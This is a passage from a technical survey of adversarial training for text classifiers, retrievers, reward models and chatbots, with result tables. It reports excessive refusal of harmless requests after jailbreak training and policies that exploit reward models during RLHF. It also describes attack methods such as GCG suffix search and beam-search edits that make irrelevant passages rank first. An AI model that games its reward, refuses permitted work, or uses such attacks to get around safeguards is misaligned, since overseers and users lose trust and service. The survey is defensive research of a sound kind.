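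Accuracy on clean text showed no matching gain. In the word-level experiment by Huang and colleagues, it was 84.8% after ordinary training, 85.4% with random swaps and 85.0% with gradient-chosen swaps.

Exhaustive testing also shows that testing a model with the same attack used to train it can be misleading. On film reviews with typing errors, the gradient-trained model scored 74.9% under HotFlip's attack and the randomly trained one scored 37.8%, a lead of 37 points. The lead was only 12 points when Huang and colleagues checked every permitted version. HotFlip also missed harmful synonyms, including one case where a model changed its answer when "provides" became "gives" in a sentence about what Hollywood "too rarely provides".

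These experiments still vary more than the choice of replacement word. The gradient search also chooses which positions to edit, and a random draw may make fewer edits than allowed. The advantage of gradient-chosen swaps could therefore come partly from changing words that matter more, or from changing more words.

Zhang and colleagues also compared gradient-guided search with exact search in their method, A3T, which uses a calculated bound to cover synonym swaps and a search to pick deletions and duplications. When they replaced HotFlip's gradient-guided search with one that tried every option, exhaustive accuracy in the three word-level experiments rose from 70.2% to 71.2%, from 57.7% to 62.7% and from 55.1% to 59.8%. Harder examples therefore helped when the permitted edits were mild, and the gradient's estimate captured only part of the available benefit.

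### Filling the same gap in a program

Work on computer programs comes closest to holding the swap positions fixed. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) trained models to guess a function's name from its code. They prepared eight kinds of edit that don't change the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding a print statement. Most of these edits leave one gap for a name or a piece of text, which either a random token or the gradient's top choice can fill. The correct function name is the same in both cases, so wrong labels can't distort the comparison.

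For each program, both kinds of training filled the gaps, measured the loss for all eight edits and trained on the edit with the highest loss. A simpler baseline added one randomly chosen edit without measuring any losses. The table shows F1 scores averaged over two networks and four datasets.

| Training | Clean programs | Gradient-based attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 21.0 |
| One random edit | 36.6 | 22.8 |
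| Worst of eight edits, random tokens | 39.6 | 27.7 |
| Worst of eight edits, gradient-chosen tokens | 39.8 | 30.8 |

Choosing swaps by gradient added 3.1 points under attack and almost nothing on clean programs. The gain under attack appeared for both networks on all four datasets, but the test attack also chose its tokens by gradient, which favours gradient-based training. Against attacks with random tokens, the two methods protected the models about equally well.

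Training with random tokens achieved about two-thirds of the total gain under attack. Picking the worst of eight edits by measured loss seems to have helped more than picking the token by gradient. It added 4.9 points over the simpler baseline, although that baseline also had a different training objective. Similarly, in the shortlist test on GPT-2, measuring the loss contributed more than the gradient's first choice.

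The results don't transfer directly to ordinary sentences. A programmer can rename a variable to almost anything without changing what the program does, but few words in a film review can be replaced as freely.

The character-level translation experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues gives stronger support for using the gradient to choose edits. Both the random and the gradient-guided training drew the type of edit according to its frequency in natural misspellings, so the gradient decided only details such as which letter to change. Random edits reduced an ordinary model's performance almost as much as gradient-chosen ones, but training on random edits gave far less protection against gradient-chosen edits than training on gradient-chosen edits did.

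Two kinds of edit can therefore do similar damage to an untrained model but differ greatly as training material. This is another reason not to treat the 2026 damage figures as a forecast of training results. The translation comparison may be flawed, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they had to mix clean text with the gradient-chosen edits to maintain quality on clean text, and the model trained on random edits may not have had the same mix.

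### The cost of each altered example

The table shows the estimated computation needed to find the swaps for one 128-token text with 38 changed positions (about 30%), measured in forward passes through the model. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so finding a gradient takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. Training on the finished copy takes the equivalent of another three with every method.

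| Method | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens, synonyms or EDA | none | 0 |
| Masked-model words, all gaps at once | 1 pass of the masked model | about 1 |
| Masked-model words, one gap at a time | 38 passes of the masked model | about 38 |
| Embedding noise, one step | 1 gradient | 3 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps, all at once | 1 gradient | 3 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps, new gradient each time | 38 gradients | 114 |
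| Worst of 50 random tokens | 38 × 50 passes | 1,900 |
| Gradient shortlist of 50, then measured | 38 × (3 + 50) | 2,014 |

The compute figures for masked-model words assume a masked model about the same size as the model being trained. Word dropout, one of the fast alternatives that Takase and Kiyono describe for translation, also belongs in the first row.

The gradient method that needs the least computation doubles the computation per copy, from three units to six, so a developer could train on two random copies instead of one gradient-chosen copy. Wei and Zou recommend 16 altered copies per sentence for a training set of 500, eight for 2,000, and four for 5,000 or more, where they found that further copies didn't help. Extra random copies may therefore be a weak substitute for gradient-chosen ones when data is plentiful.

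The method that Chan and colleagues used takes several hundred times as much compute as training on the copy, almost all of it for testing candidate tokens. The gradient adds only 6% to the compute needed to test 50 random tokens per position, so even a slightly better shortlist would justify it. But 2,000 passes on one example may still be too many for any training method, so the single-gradient method is the more realistic alternative to random swaps.

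### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

No published experiment appears to train models on ordinary text with the same positions and the same candidate words, and change only the rule that picks among the candidates. Such an experiment could draw the positions once for each sentence, list the permitted synonyms for each position, and compare four rules:

1. Pick a candidate at random.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest first-order score.
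3. Measure the loss for a few random candidates and pick the worst.
4. Measure the loss for the same number of candidates from the top of the gradient's ranking and pick the worst.

Comparing the first two rules would show what the gradient contributes when the training procedure doesn't measure the loss. Comparing the last two would show whether the gradient still helps when it does. Comparing random choice with the third rule would show the benefit of harder examples chosen without the gradient.

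The lists would need to be long enough for the rules to differ. If each word has five synonyms and the procedure allows five measurements, the third and fourth rules always give the same result. All four rules should also make the same number of swaps, so none should be allowed to keep the original word.

Human readers should label a sample of the copies from each rule, because the rules that select for high loss will probably produce more wrong labels. The models then need tests on clean text, on every permitted version of short sentences, and against an attack that takes its synonyms from another source. Each rule also needs several training runs. In the word-level experiment by Huang and colleagues, gradient-chosen swaps led by 3.0 points, but the test set had only about 1,800 sentences, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point before any variation between runs.

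Finally, the experiment should compare the rules twice, once with equal numbers of copies and once with equal computation. In the second comparison, the random rule would make two copies for every one made with the gradient.

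## Search and reward models trained on gradient-chosen swaps

A fair test of gradient-chosen swaps requires people to check whether the altered sentences still fit their labels. This check matters less for models that score texts, because they can be trained on altered texts without labeling them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained three kinds of scoring model on gradient-chosen swaps and compared them with models trained on random edits, embedding noise, inserted sentences and paraphrases.

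### Models that score texts

Search engines often use two scoring models in turn. A retriever converts the query and every passage into vectors separately and scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the query, which is fast enough for millions of passages. A reranker then rescores the best passages by processing each one together with the query, which takes far more computation per passage.

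A reward model scores a chatbot's responses to a prompt. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Developers then use its scores to train the chatbot.

All three fail when they score a worse text above a better one, such as an irrelevant passage above a relevant one or a rejected response above the preferred one. These failures are easier to count than those of a model that writes text, where someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. An advertiser can exploit such failures by planting a passage that ranks first for unrelated queries, and a chatbot in training can drift towards bad responses that its reward model overrates.

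### The hinge penalty

For each text in a training batch, Tamber and colleagues make one gradient-chosen token swap. They use the first-order score, but with the gradient of the model's own output score in place of the gradient of the loss, so the swap is one that should make the text score higher. They then add a squared hinge penalty to the ordinary loss:

```
penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²
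```

Here s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score of the altered text, and w is a weight. If a swap raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.6, the penalty is 0.36w. If it lowers the score to 0.5, there is no penalty. The logit pairing used with FGPM would penalise both changes.

Because the penalty works in only one direction, the swap doesn't have to preserve the meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a helpful response may make it worse, and the model can score it lower without penalty. The penalty trains the model wrongly only if the swap really improves the text, for example by correcting a mistake in a rejected response. A search for higher scores will find such swaps more often than random selection would, but changing a single token rarely improves a text much.

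The other training methods work as follows:

- Random string edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. The hinge penalty is the same.
- Embedding noise takes a single gradient step from a random point near the original embeddings, and the model trains on the clean and noisy versions together.
- Inserted sentences have nothing to do with the text around them, and the hinge penalty applies if they raise its score. For the search models, training also inserts the query itself into irrelevant passages and penalises the model if they then outscore the relevant one.
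- Paraphrases come from a language model. The penalty is the squared difference between the two scores, so it applies in both directions.

Tamber and colleagues trained with each method at three strengths, set by the penalty's weight or the size of the noise. The medium strength was the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. The retriever was about the size of BERT, the reranker had 0.6 billion parameters, and the reward model had 3 billion.

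### A search of up to 512 steps

To test the models, the researchers edited irrelevant passages and rejected responses until they won. To win, an edited passage had to rank first, among 8.8 million passages for the retriever and 100 for the reranker, and an edited response had to outscore the preferred one. The reward-model test used 100 prompts with three rejected responses each.

The attack was a beam search that kept 16 versions of the text. At each step it made 16 variants of each version, scored all 256, and kept the best 16, including up to eight from the step before. It ran for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 scored variants per text.

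A shorter search gave a misleading result. With eight versions, eight variants of each and 128 steps, strong random-edit training appeared to cut the success rate of random-edit attacks on the retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full search, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

The table gives the success rate of the gradient-guided attack after medium-strength training, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

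| Model | Ordinary training | Gradient-chosen swaps | Random edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 88.0% (176) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 88.3% (178) | 95.2% (106) |
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (18) | 100% (20) |

Training the reward model on gradient-chosen swaps lowered the attack success rate by 27 points, while training it on random edits lowered it by 7. Part of the rise in average steps comes from counting each failed attack as 512 steps. Without the failures, the average is about 140 steps for the gradient-trained reward model and 73 for the ordinary one, so even the successful attacks took nearly twice as many steps.

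The retriever gained almost nothing from either method. A retriever of this size may be an especially easy target. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that newer, larger retrievers varied substantially under a gradient-guided attack. That attack was also harder to carry out, because its documents had to rank in the top 20 for queries it had not been optimised on.

### Where random edits protected better

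Gradient-guided training has an advantage in the table above because it resembles the gradient-guided attack. Tamber and colleagues also attacked the models with random string edits and with words proposed by a masked language model. The next table shows the average number of steps under all three attacks, where higher is better.

| Model and attack | Gradient-trained, medium | Random-trained, medium | Gradient-trained, strong | Random-trained, strong |
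| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, gradient swaps | 258 | 176 | 382 | 281 |
| Reward model, random edits | 226 | 256 | 403 | 408 |
| Reward model, language-model words | 76 | 71 | 140 | 106 |
| Reranker, gradient swaps | 178 | 106 | 188 | 168 |
| Reranker, random edits | 202 | 270 | 204 | 450 |
| Reranker, language-model words | 111 | 115 | 107 | 138 |
| Retriever, gradient swaps | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
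| Retriever, random edits | 66 | 161 | 76 | 263 |
| Retriever, language-model words | 35 | 39 | 39 | 46 |

Random-edit training produced the better retriever under every attack, including the gradient-guided one. It also produced the better reranker under the two attacks that don't use gradients, although the difference under the attack using language-model words is negligible at medium strength.

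The reward model results best support training on gradient-chosen swaps. At the strong setting, the gradient-guided attack succeeded on 42.0% of responses after gradient training and 70.0% after random-edit training. The two methods protected about equally well against random edits, which succeeded on 30.3% of responses after gradient training and 29.7% after random-edit training. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same pattern in character-level translation.

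The weight of the "strong" penalty differed between methods, however. For the reranker, it was 64 for random edits but only 4 for gradient-chosen swaps, so the larger weight may explain some of the random edits' lead there. For the reward model, the weights were closer, at 32 and 16 respectively.

The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect either, because the random edits changed characters and whole words while the gradient-chosen edits replaced tokens. A matched control would replace randomly chosen tokens with other random tokens and apply the same penalty.

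The attack with language-model words still succeeded against the medium-strength gradient-trained reward model 97.0% of the time. Some of these successes may not be errors, because hundreds of fluent substitutions can completely rewrite a short passage and could make it relevant to the query. Tamber and colleagues similarly caution that many single swaps of this kind may be valid in context.

### Inserted sentences

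Training on swaps hardly protected the models against inserted text. Tamber and colleagues tested this by inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred response and counting any rise in its score as a failure. The inserted sentences differed from those used in training.

| Training, medium strength | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
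| Gradient-chosen swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Random edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Embedding noise | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |

This is likely because swapped tokens tend to leave garbled text, while an inserted sentence is fluent. A model that has learned to give garbled text a low score won't necessarily give one to an advertisement in good English.

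Training on inserted sentences made the reward model somewhat harder to attack with gradient-guided swaps, raising the average attack length from 94 to 142 steps. It made the reranker slightly easier to attack, lowering the average from 62 to 52 steps.

### Paraphrases help with changes that nobody searched for

Paraphrase training gave little protection. The gradient-guided attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time on the reward model and 98.3% on the reranker.

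This seems to contradict *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model in much the same way and found it more robust. The paper tested the model on 28 kinds of change, such as typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. On ordinary conversations, these changes cut a standard reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the paraphrase-trained model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. Using the paraphrases for ordinary data augmentation helped less, giving 80.8% accuracy on the changed texts.

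The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues chose their changes in advance, without using the model. A model can handle most typos and still fail on the worst one that a search finds among thousands. The paraphrase-trained model also lost 1.7 to 5.7 points of accuracy on unchanged text in each of the four categories they tested.

### Combined training and ordinary performance

Tamber and colleagues then combined gradient-chosen swaps, random edits, inserted sentences and embedding noise. To save computation, they applied only one of the first three, chosen at random, to each text, but added noise to every token.

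The combined reward model did slightly better than the specialised ones against both gradient-guided and random edits, with attack success rates of 64.7% and 62.7%. Against inserted sentences, it matched the model trained on them, at 0.03%. The combined reranker was less robust to the gradient-guided attack than the one trained only on gradient-chosen swaps (94.5% compared with 88.3%), perhaps because it was trained on fewer of them.

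None of this reduced ordinary performance much. For the search models, the table gives the average quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. For the reward model, it gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the right response.

| Training, medium strength | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
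| Random edits | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Embedding noise | 58.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Combined | 57.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Gradient-chosen swaps left ordinary performance almost unchanged. The small gains in search came from the other methods, especially embedding noise. At the strong setting, gradient-chosen swaps lowered the retriever's score to 56.3.

More preference data may help make a reward model robust, but neither data nor model size does so reliably. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as the researchers knew, without adversarial training. The gradient-guided attack succeeded against the 3-billion-weight model 68.3% of the time, the same rate as against the researchers' own gradient-trained model, though it needed more steps (308 compared with 258). It succeeded 86.3% of the time against the 1-billion-weight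 model and 88.0% of the time against the 8-billion-weight model.

### Reward hacking

A reward model's weaknesses matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far the policy moves from where it started:

```
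objective = reward − β · divergence from the original model
```

The divergence measures how much the policy's word probabilities have changed, and β sets how strongly to penalize that change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy often exploits errors in the reward model. The reward then keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. This is in effect an attack on the reward model, although the policy searches by trial and error and doesn't need the gradient at each word.

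Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 8 billion weights against either an ordinary reward model or a combined one of the same size. Those trained against the combined models drifted less from the original model. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

| Strength of combined training | β | Combined preferred | Tie | Ordinary preferred |
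| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. RLHF with the ordinary reward model had a larger effect. At the lower β, the judge preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one by 55.5% to 39.2%.

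That result also means that hacking had not ruined the ordinary policy. Less drift together with better responses fits the explanation that the combined reward model was harder to exploit. Less drift alone would be weak evidence for this, since a policy that learns less also drifts less. The experiment did not directly measure how often either policy exploited its reward model.

The improvement can't be credited to gradient-chosen swaps, because Tamber and colleagues didn't train a policy against a reward model trained only on those swaps. If the three text changes were equally common, only a third of the responses in combined training had a gradient-chosen swap. The inserted sentences may have mattered more, since a policy usually writes fluent text rather than the odd tokens that gradient-guided swaps produce.

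Better accuracy could also explain part of the gain. The medium-strength combined reward model picked the right response 67.8% of the time, against 66.9% for the ordinary one. But the high-strength model was right only 67.1% of the time, and its loss on held-out data was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, yet its policies did just as well, so robustness probably contributed too. Training four more policies, each against a reward model with one of the four methods left out, would show which methods matter.

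### Other defences against reward hacking

Another way to find hard examples for a reward model is to train a policy to write them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model, and did this twice. Adding more than about 1,000 made the final policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

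With the new reward model, RLHF kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps. It was also more stable than with a reward model trained on responses taken at random from other prompts, although that method took less compute and still did well. This is evidence for searching for hard examples, but not for choosing words by gradient. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

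Bukharin and colleagues also tried TextFooler's synonym swaps on three large reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model and human judges disagreed about which of two responses was better. TextFooler succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, while the trained policy succeeded 79% to 100%. Synonym swaps may be poor material for training large reward models because they seldom expose a mistake.

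A reward model that ranks well on a standard benchmark can still make such mistakes. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model scored optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time, though it gave random gibberish low scores.

Several later defences don't alter any training text. Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged but give some responses less weight when training the policy. For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change for training to push the response's probability in the opposite direction, and they give less weight to responses for which a tiny change is enough. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to exploit the reward model and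 another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal vectors. The second model then lowers the reward for suspicious responses during RLHF.

*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's weights without gradient updates. It uses a small set of good and hacked responses to find directions in the model's internal vectors that are associated with hacking, then removes those directions from the weights that produce the final score. On 1,203 pairs of good and hacked responses, it outperformed methods that retrain the reward model.

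## Large language models: searched tokens and embedding noise

Unlike a classifier or reward model, a chatbot writes its own answer, and most requests have many good answers. Researchers who train chatbots on hard examples therefore usually have a narrower goal, getting the model to refuse harmful requests. Most now add a short string of tokens after the request instead of replacing words in it. They use the gradient to choose the tokens and train the model to refuse despite them.

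### Searching for a string

The usual search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, which repeats the shortlist-and-measure procedure many times on one text. It starts with an arbitrary string of added tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for these tokens, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one with the best measured result. The best result is the highest loss on the correct label for a classifier, or the lowest loss on a particular harmful answer for a chatbot. For a chatbot, the search therefore looks for negative first-order scores instead of positive ones.

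Training then works against the search. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out an objective that later work adapted:

```
total = − log(1 − P(harmful answer | request + string))
        − log P(refusal | request + string)
        + ordinary loss on ordinary conversations
```

Suppose the model, given a string, assigns a probability of 0.6 to the harmful answer and 0.3 to the refusal. The first two terms are then 0.92 and 1.20. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the terms fall to 0.05 and 0.11. The last term is meant to stop the model from refusing everything.

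### Meaning survives, but fluency doesn't

Adding a string of tokens to a harmful request leaves its original words unchanged, so refusal is still the right answer. This largely avoids the wrong labels that affected many word-swap experiments. Wrong labels could still occur in classification, because added tokens might happen to praise or condemn a film. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, designed two of their six classification tasks so that added tokens couldn't change the label, and checked a random sample of altered texts from the other four by hand.

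The drawback is that the strings look nothing like natural text. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text can catch many of them (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025, *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*), although newer attacks are designed to be fluent enough to get past it. Training on such strings also gives a model little practice with fluent attacks, such as a harmful request reworded to sound legitimate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training. It also reports that ordinary data augmentation helps noticeably with natural variation in wording and requires little computation.

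### Adversarial training in HarmBench

GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find one string for a model with 7 billion weights. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, avoided starting each search from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 test cases. At each training step they took eight cases from the pool, improved their strings with five rounds of search against the current model, and updated the weights. Every 50 steps they reset 20% of the pool to keep the strings varied.

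Searching for eight new strings at each of the 500 steps would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours, at 20 minutes per string. With the pool, the whole training run took 128 processor-hours, or 16 hours on eight processors.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as those where another language model rewrites the request. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model without the training scored 6.5.

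The loss was larger than that modest drop suggested. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also commands. When asked politely, it told the story, but it also answered some harmful requests. Multiple-choice tests had missed this because researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. *MixAT* later tested the model on 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusal. It complied with 33.6% of them, compared with 98.8% for a similar model without adversarial training.

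Searching for shorter strings may take less computation. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models on searched strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of up to 120. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier paper's theory and experiments indicate that training at one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length.

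### How the protection scales

Howe and colleagues studied how this kind of training changes with model size and the computation available to each side. They trained classifiers built on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion. The tasks included detecting spam and classifying film reviews. In each round, they searched for ten-token strings to add to 200 texts, put the results in a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean text.

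On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

The study also includes something close to the random control that most earlier experiments lacked. Howe and colleagues trained some models on random strings, drawing ten new tokens at a time until the model failed or the budget ran out, then attacked them with GCG. This training reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. Gradient-searched strings therefore seem to be much better training material than random ones, though the comparison favours them because the test attacks used the same search that produced those strings.

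Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that was not used in their training. BEAST builds its string from a language model's likely next tokens, and it got past a perplexity filter in a small test. Large models trained with attack strings at the end of the text kept most of their protection when the string came nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones kept less. Models of every size remained vulnerable to strings at the beginning.

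Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. At every size, the attacker had the advantage, because when the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the effort. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender could eventually gain it if the trend continues.

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably harder to fool. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than a model one-fiftieth its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also reports that the benefit of size depends on the attack.

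### Replacing the search with noise

Most of R2D2's computation goes into finding tokens, so Xhonneux and colleagues left that step out. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses a similar three-part objective but adds noise to the request's embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues had done for text classifiers. Ten gradient steps adjust the noise to make the harmful answer more likely.

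Creating one example takes ten forward and ten backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a training run with CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations, takes 299 times less computation than one with R2D2. That estimate assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. By *MixAT*'s figures, the difference in running time is smaller still, with CAT taking about 13 processor-hours on a 7-billion-weight model, roughly a tenth of R2D2's time.

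Adding a string of tokens is not a small change to the embeddings of a request, so it isn't obvious that training with noise should protect against it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore ran the same training without noise, which did not make the model more robust. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding noise and its loss under GCG, although the reported p-value implies they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) works on a theoretical explanation.

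The comparison with R2D2 is less settled. Xhonneux and colleagues tested R2D2 and CAT on Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chatbot, using PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. For the released versions of the two models, *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Each study used only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, so the details of the attack or the formatting probably affect the results a great deal.

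### Noise around reworded requests

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes token search as an early approach that embedding noise made far more efficient. *MixAT* is meant to regain some of the variety of real text without a token search. In about half the training batches, a language model rewrites the harmful requests using persuasive strategies, and MixAT then adds noise to the embeddings of the rewritten text.

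The table shows results for Zephyr. Under "any attack", a harmful request counts as a failure if at least one of the attacks succeeds. "Harmless answered" is the share of the 250 harmless requests that the model complied with.

| Training | Searched strings | Persuasive rewording | Any attack | Harmless answered | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
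| Searched strings (R2D2) | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Embedding noise (CAT) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Rewording only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Rewording and noise (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some searched strings | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 and training on rewording each protect well against the kind of attack used in their training, but poorly against the other kind. Noise gives some protection against both. The combination does much better than any of them alone, and it answers more harmless requests than R2D2 or CAT.

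The last row comes closest to measuring how much the token search adds to noise training. Adding searched strings to 10% of the examples lowered GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, a difference of four requests out of 40. On Llama 3 8B the rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, and on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5.0% to 2.5%. The strings do seem to add some protection that noise doesn't, but they made training about eight times as expensive, and Zephyr complied with fewer harmless requests.

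Excessive refusal was worse on the other models. After MixAT training, Llama 3 8B and two larger Qwen models answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests, down from at least 98%. Their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by about two points or less. Most of the loss therefore comes from refusals, which a standard knowledge test doesn't measure.

### Low-rank defence and a smaller surrogate

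In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) compared searched strings with noise on classifiers and tried to make noise training even more efficient. They started from latent adversarial training, which adds gradient-chosen noise to a hidden layer's vectors instead of to the embeddings.

Their method makes two changes that together cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average. First, it freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the hidden vectors of the last 20 tokens. The correction is low-rank, so it can move those vectors in only a limited number of directions. Second, it finds the noise using a surrogate, a copy of the model without the 25% of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, and then applies the noise to the full model.

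The table gives GCG's success rate against each classifier. In the password task, the model has to decide whether two strings are identical.

| Training | Llama 8B, reviews | Qwen 3B, reviews | Pythia 1.4B, reviews | Pythia 1.4B, spam | Pythia 1.4B, passwords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Searched strings | 58% | 35% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
| Embedding noise | 8% | 35% | 19% | – | – |
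| Hidden-layer noise | 2% | 10% | 14% | 29% | 88% |
| Low-rank correction and surrogate | 15% | 26% | 33% | 8% | 52% |

On film reviews, hidden-layer noise gave the best protection and used between a twentieth and a fifth as much computation per step as searched strings. The new method used even less computation but protected less well. On passwords, the ranking reversed. These texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changes the input greatly, and noise around the original vectors seems to prepare the model poorly for that.

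Each figure is based on at most 100 texts. According to the paper, the searched strings used in training were also attached to texts from the same set, which may have inflated that method's results. But the method ran for only four to seven rounds, and He and colleagues say more rounds might have improved it.

They also attacked the classifiers with random tokens, drawing up to 500 ten-token strings for each text. Against the undefended Llama model, this worked on 93% of reviews, almost as often as GCG, which tested up to 1,280 candidates per text. After the model was trained on searched strings, random tokens worked on only 8% and GCG on 58%. An undefended model has so many weaknesses that random draws find one, but the gradient becomes more useful once the obvious ones are gone. Random tokens can still find weaknesses that the gradient misses. Against the new method on Qwen, they succeeded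 38% of the time and GCG 26%.

He and colleagues used this random baseline only as a test and did not train a model on random strings, so their results don't show how much the gradient improves the training examples.

### Gradient noise against random noise

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) compared noise created by one gradient step with the random noise used in NEFTune. Both methods add the noise to the embeddings, and the comparison was made for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest. The gradient method adds one forward and one backward pass per batch.

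Models trained on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, were tested on requests with words deleted, swapped or replaced. Gradient noise worked better than both random noise and ordinary training, by 3 to 8 points when each request contained one such change. It also raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, from 66.4% to 72.9% with a tenth of the training data but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it. For DeBERTa, a similar model, the gain on unaltered text was 23.6 points when training updated only a small set of added weights and 1.3 points when it updated all the weights.

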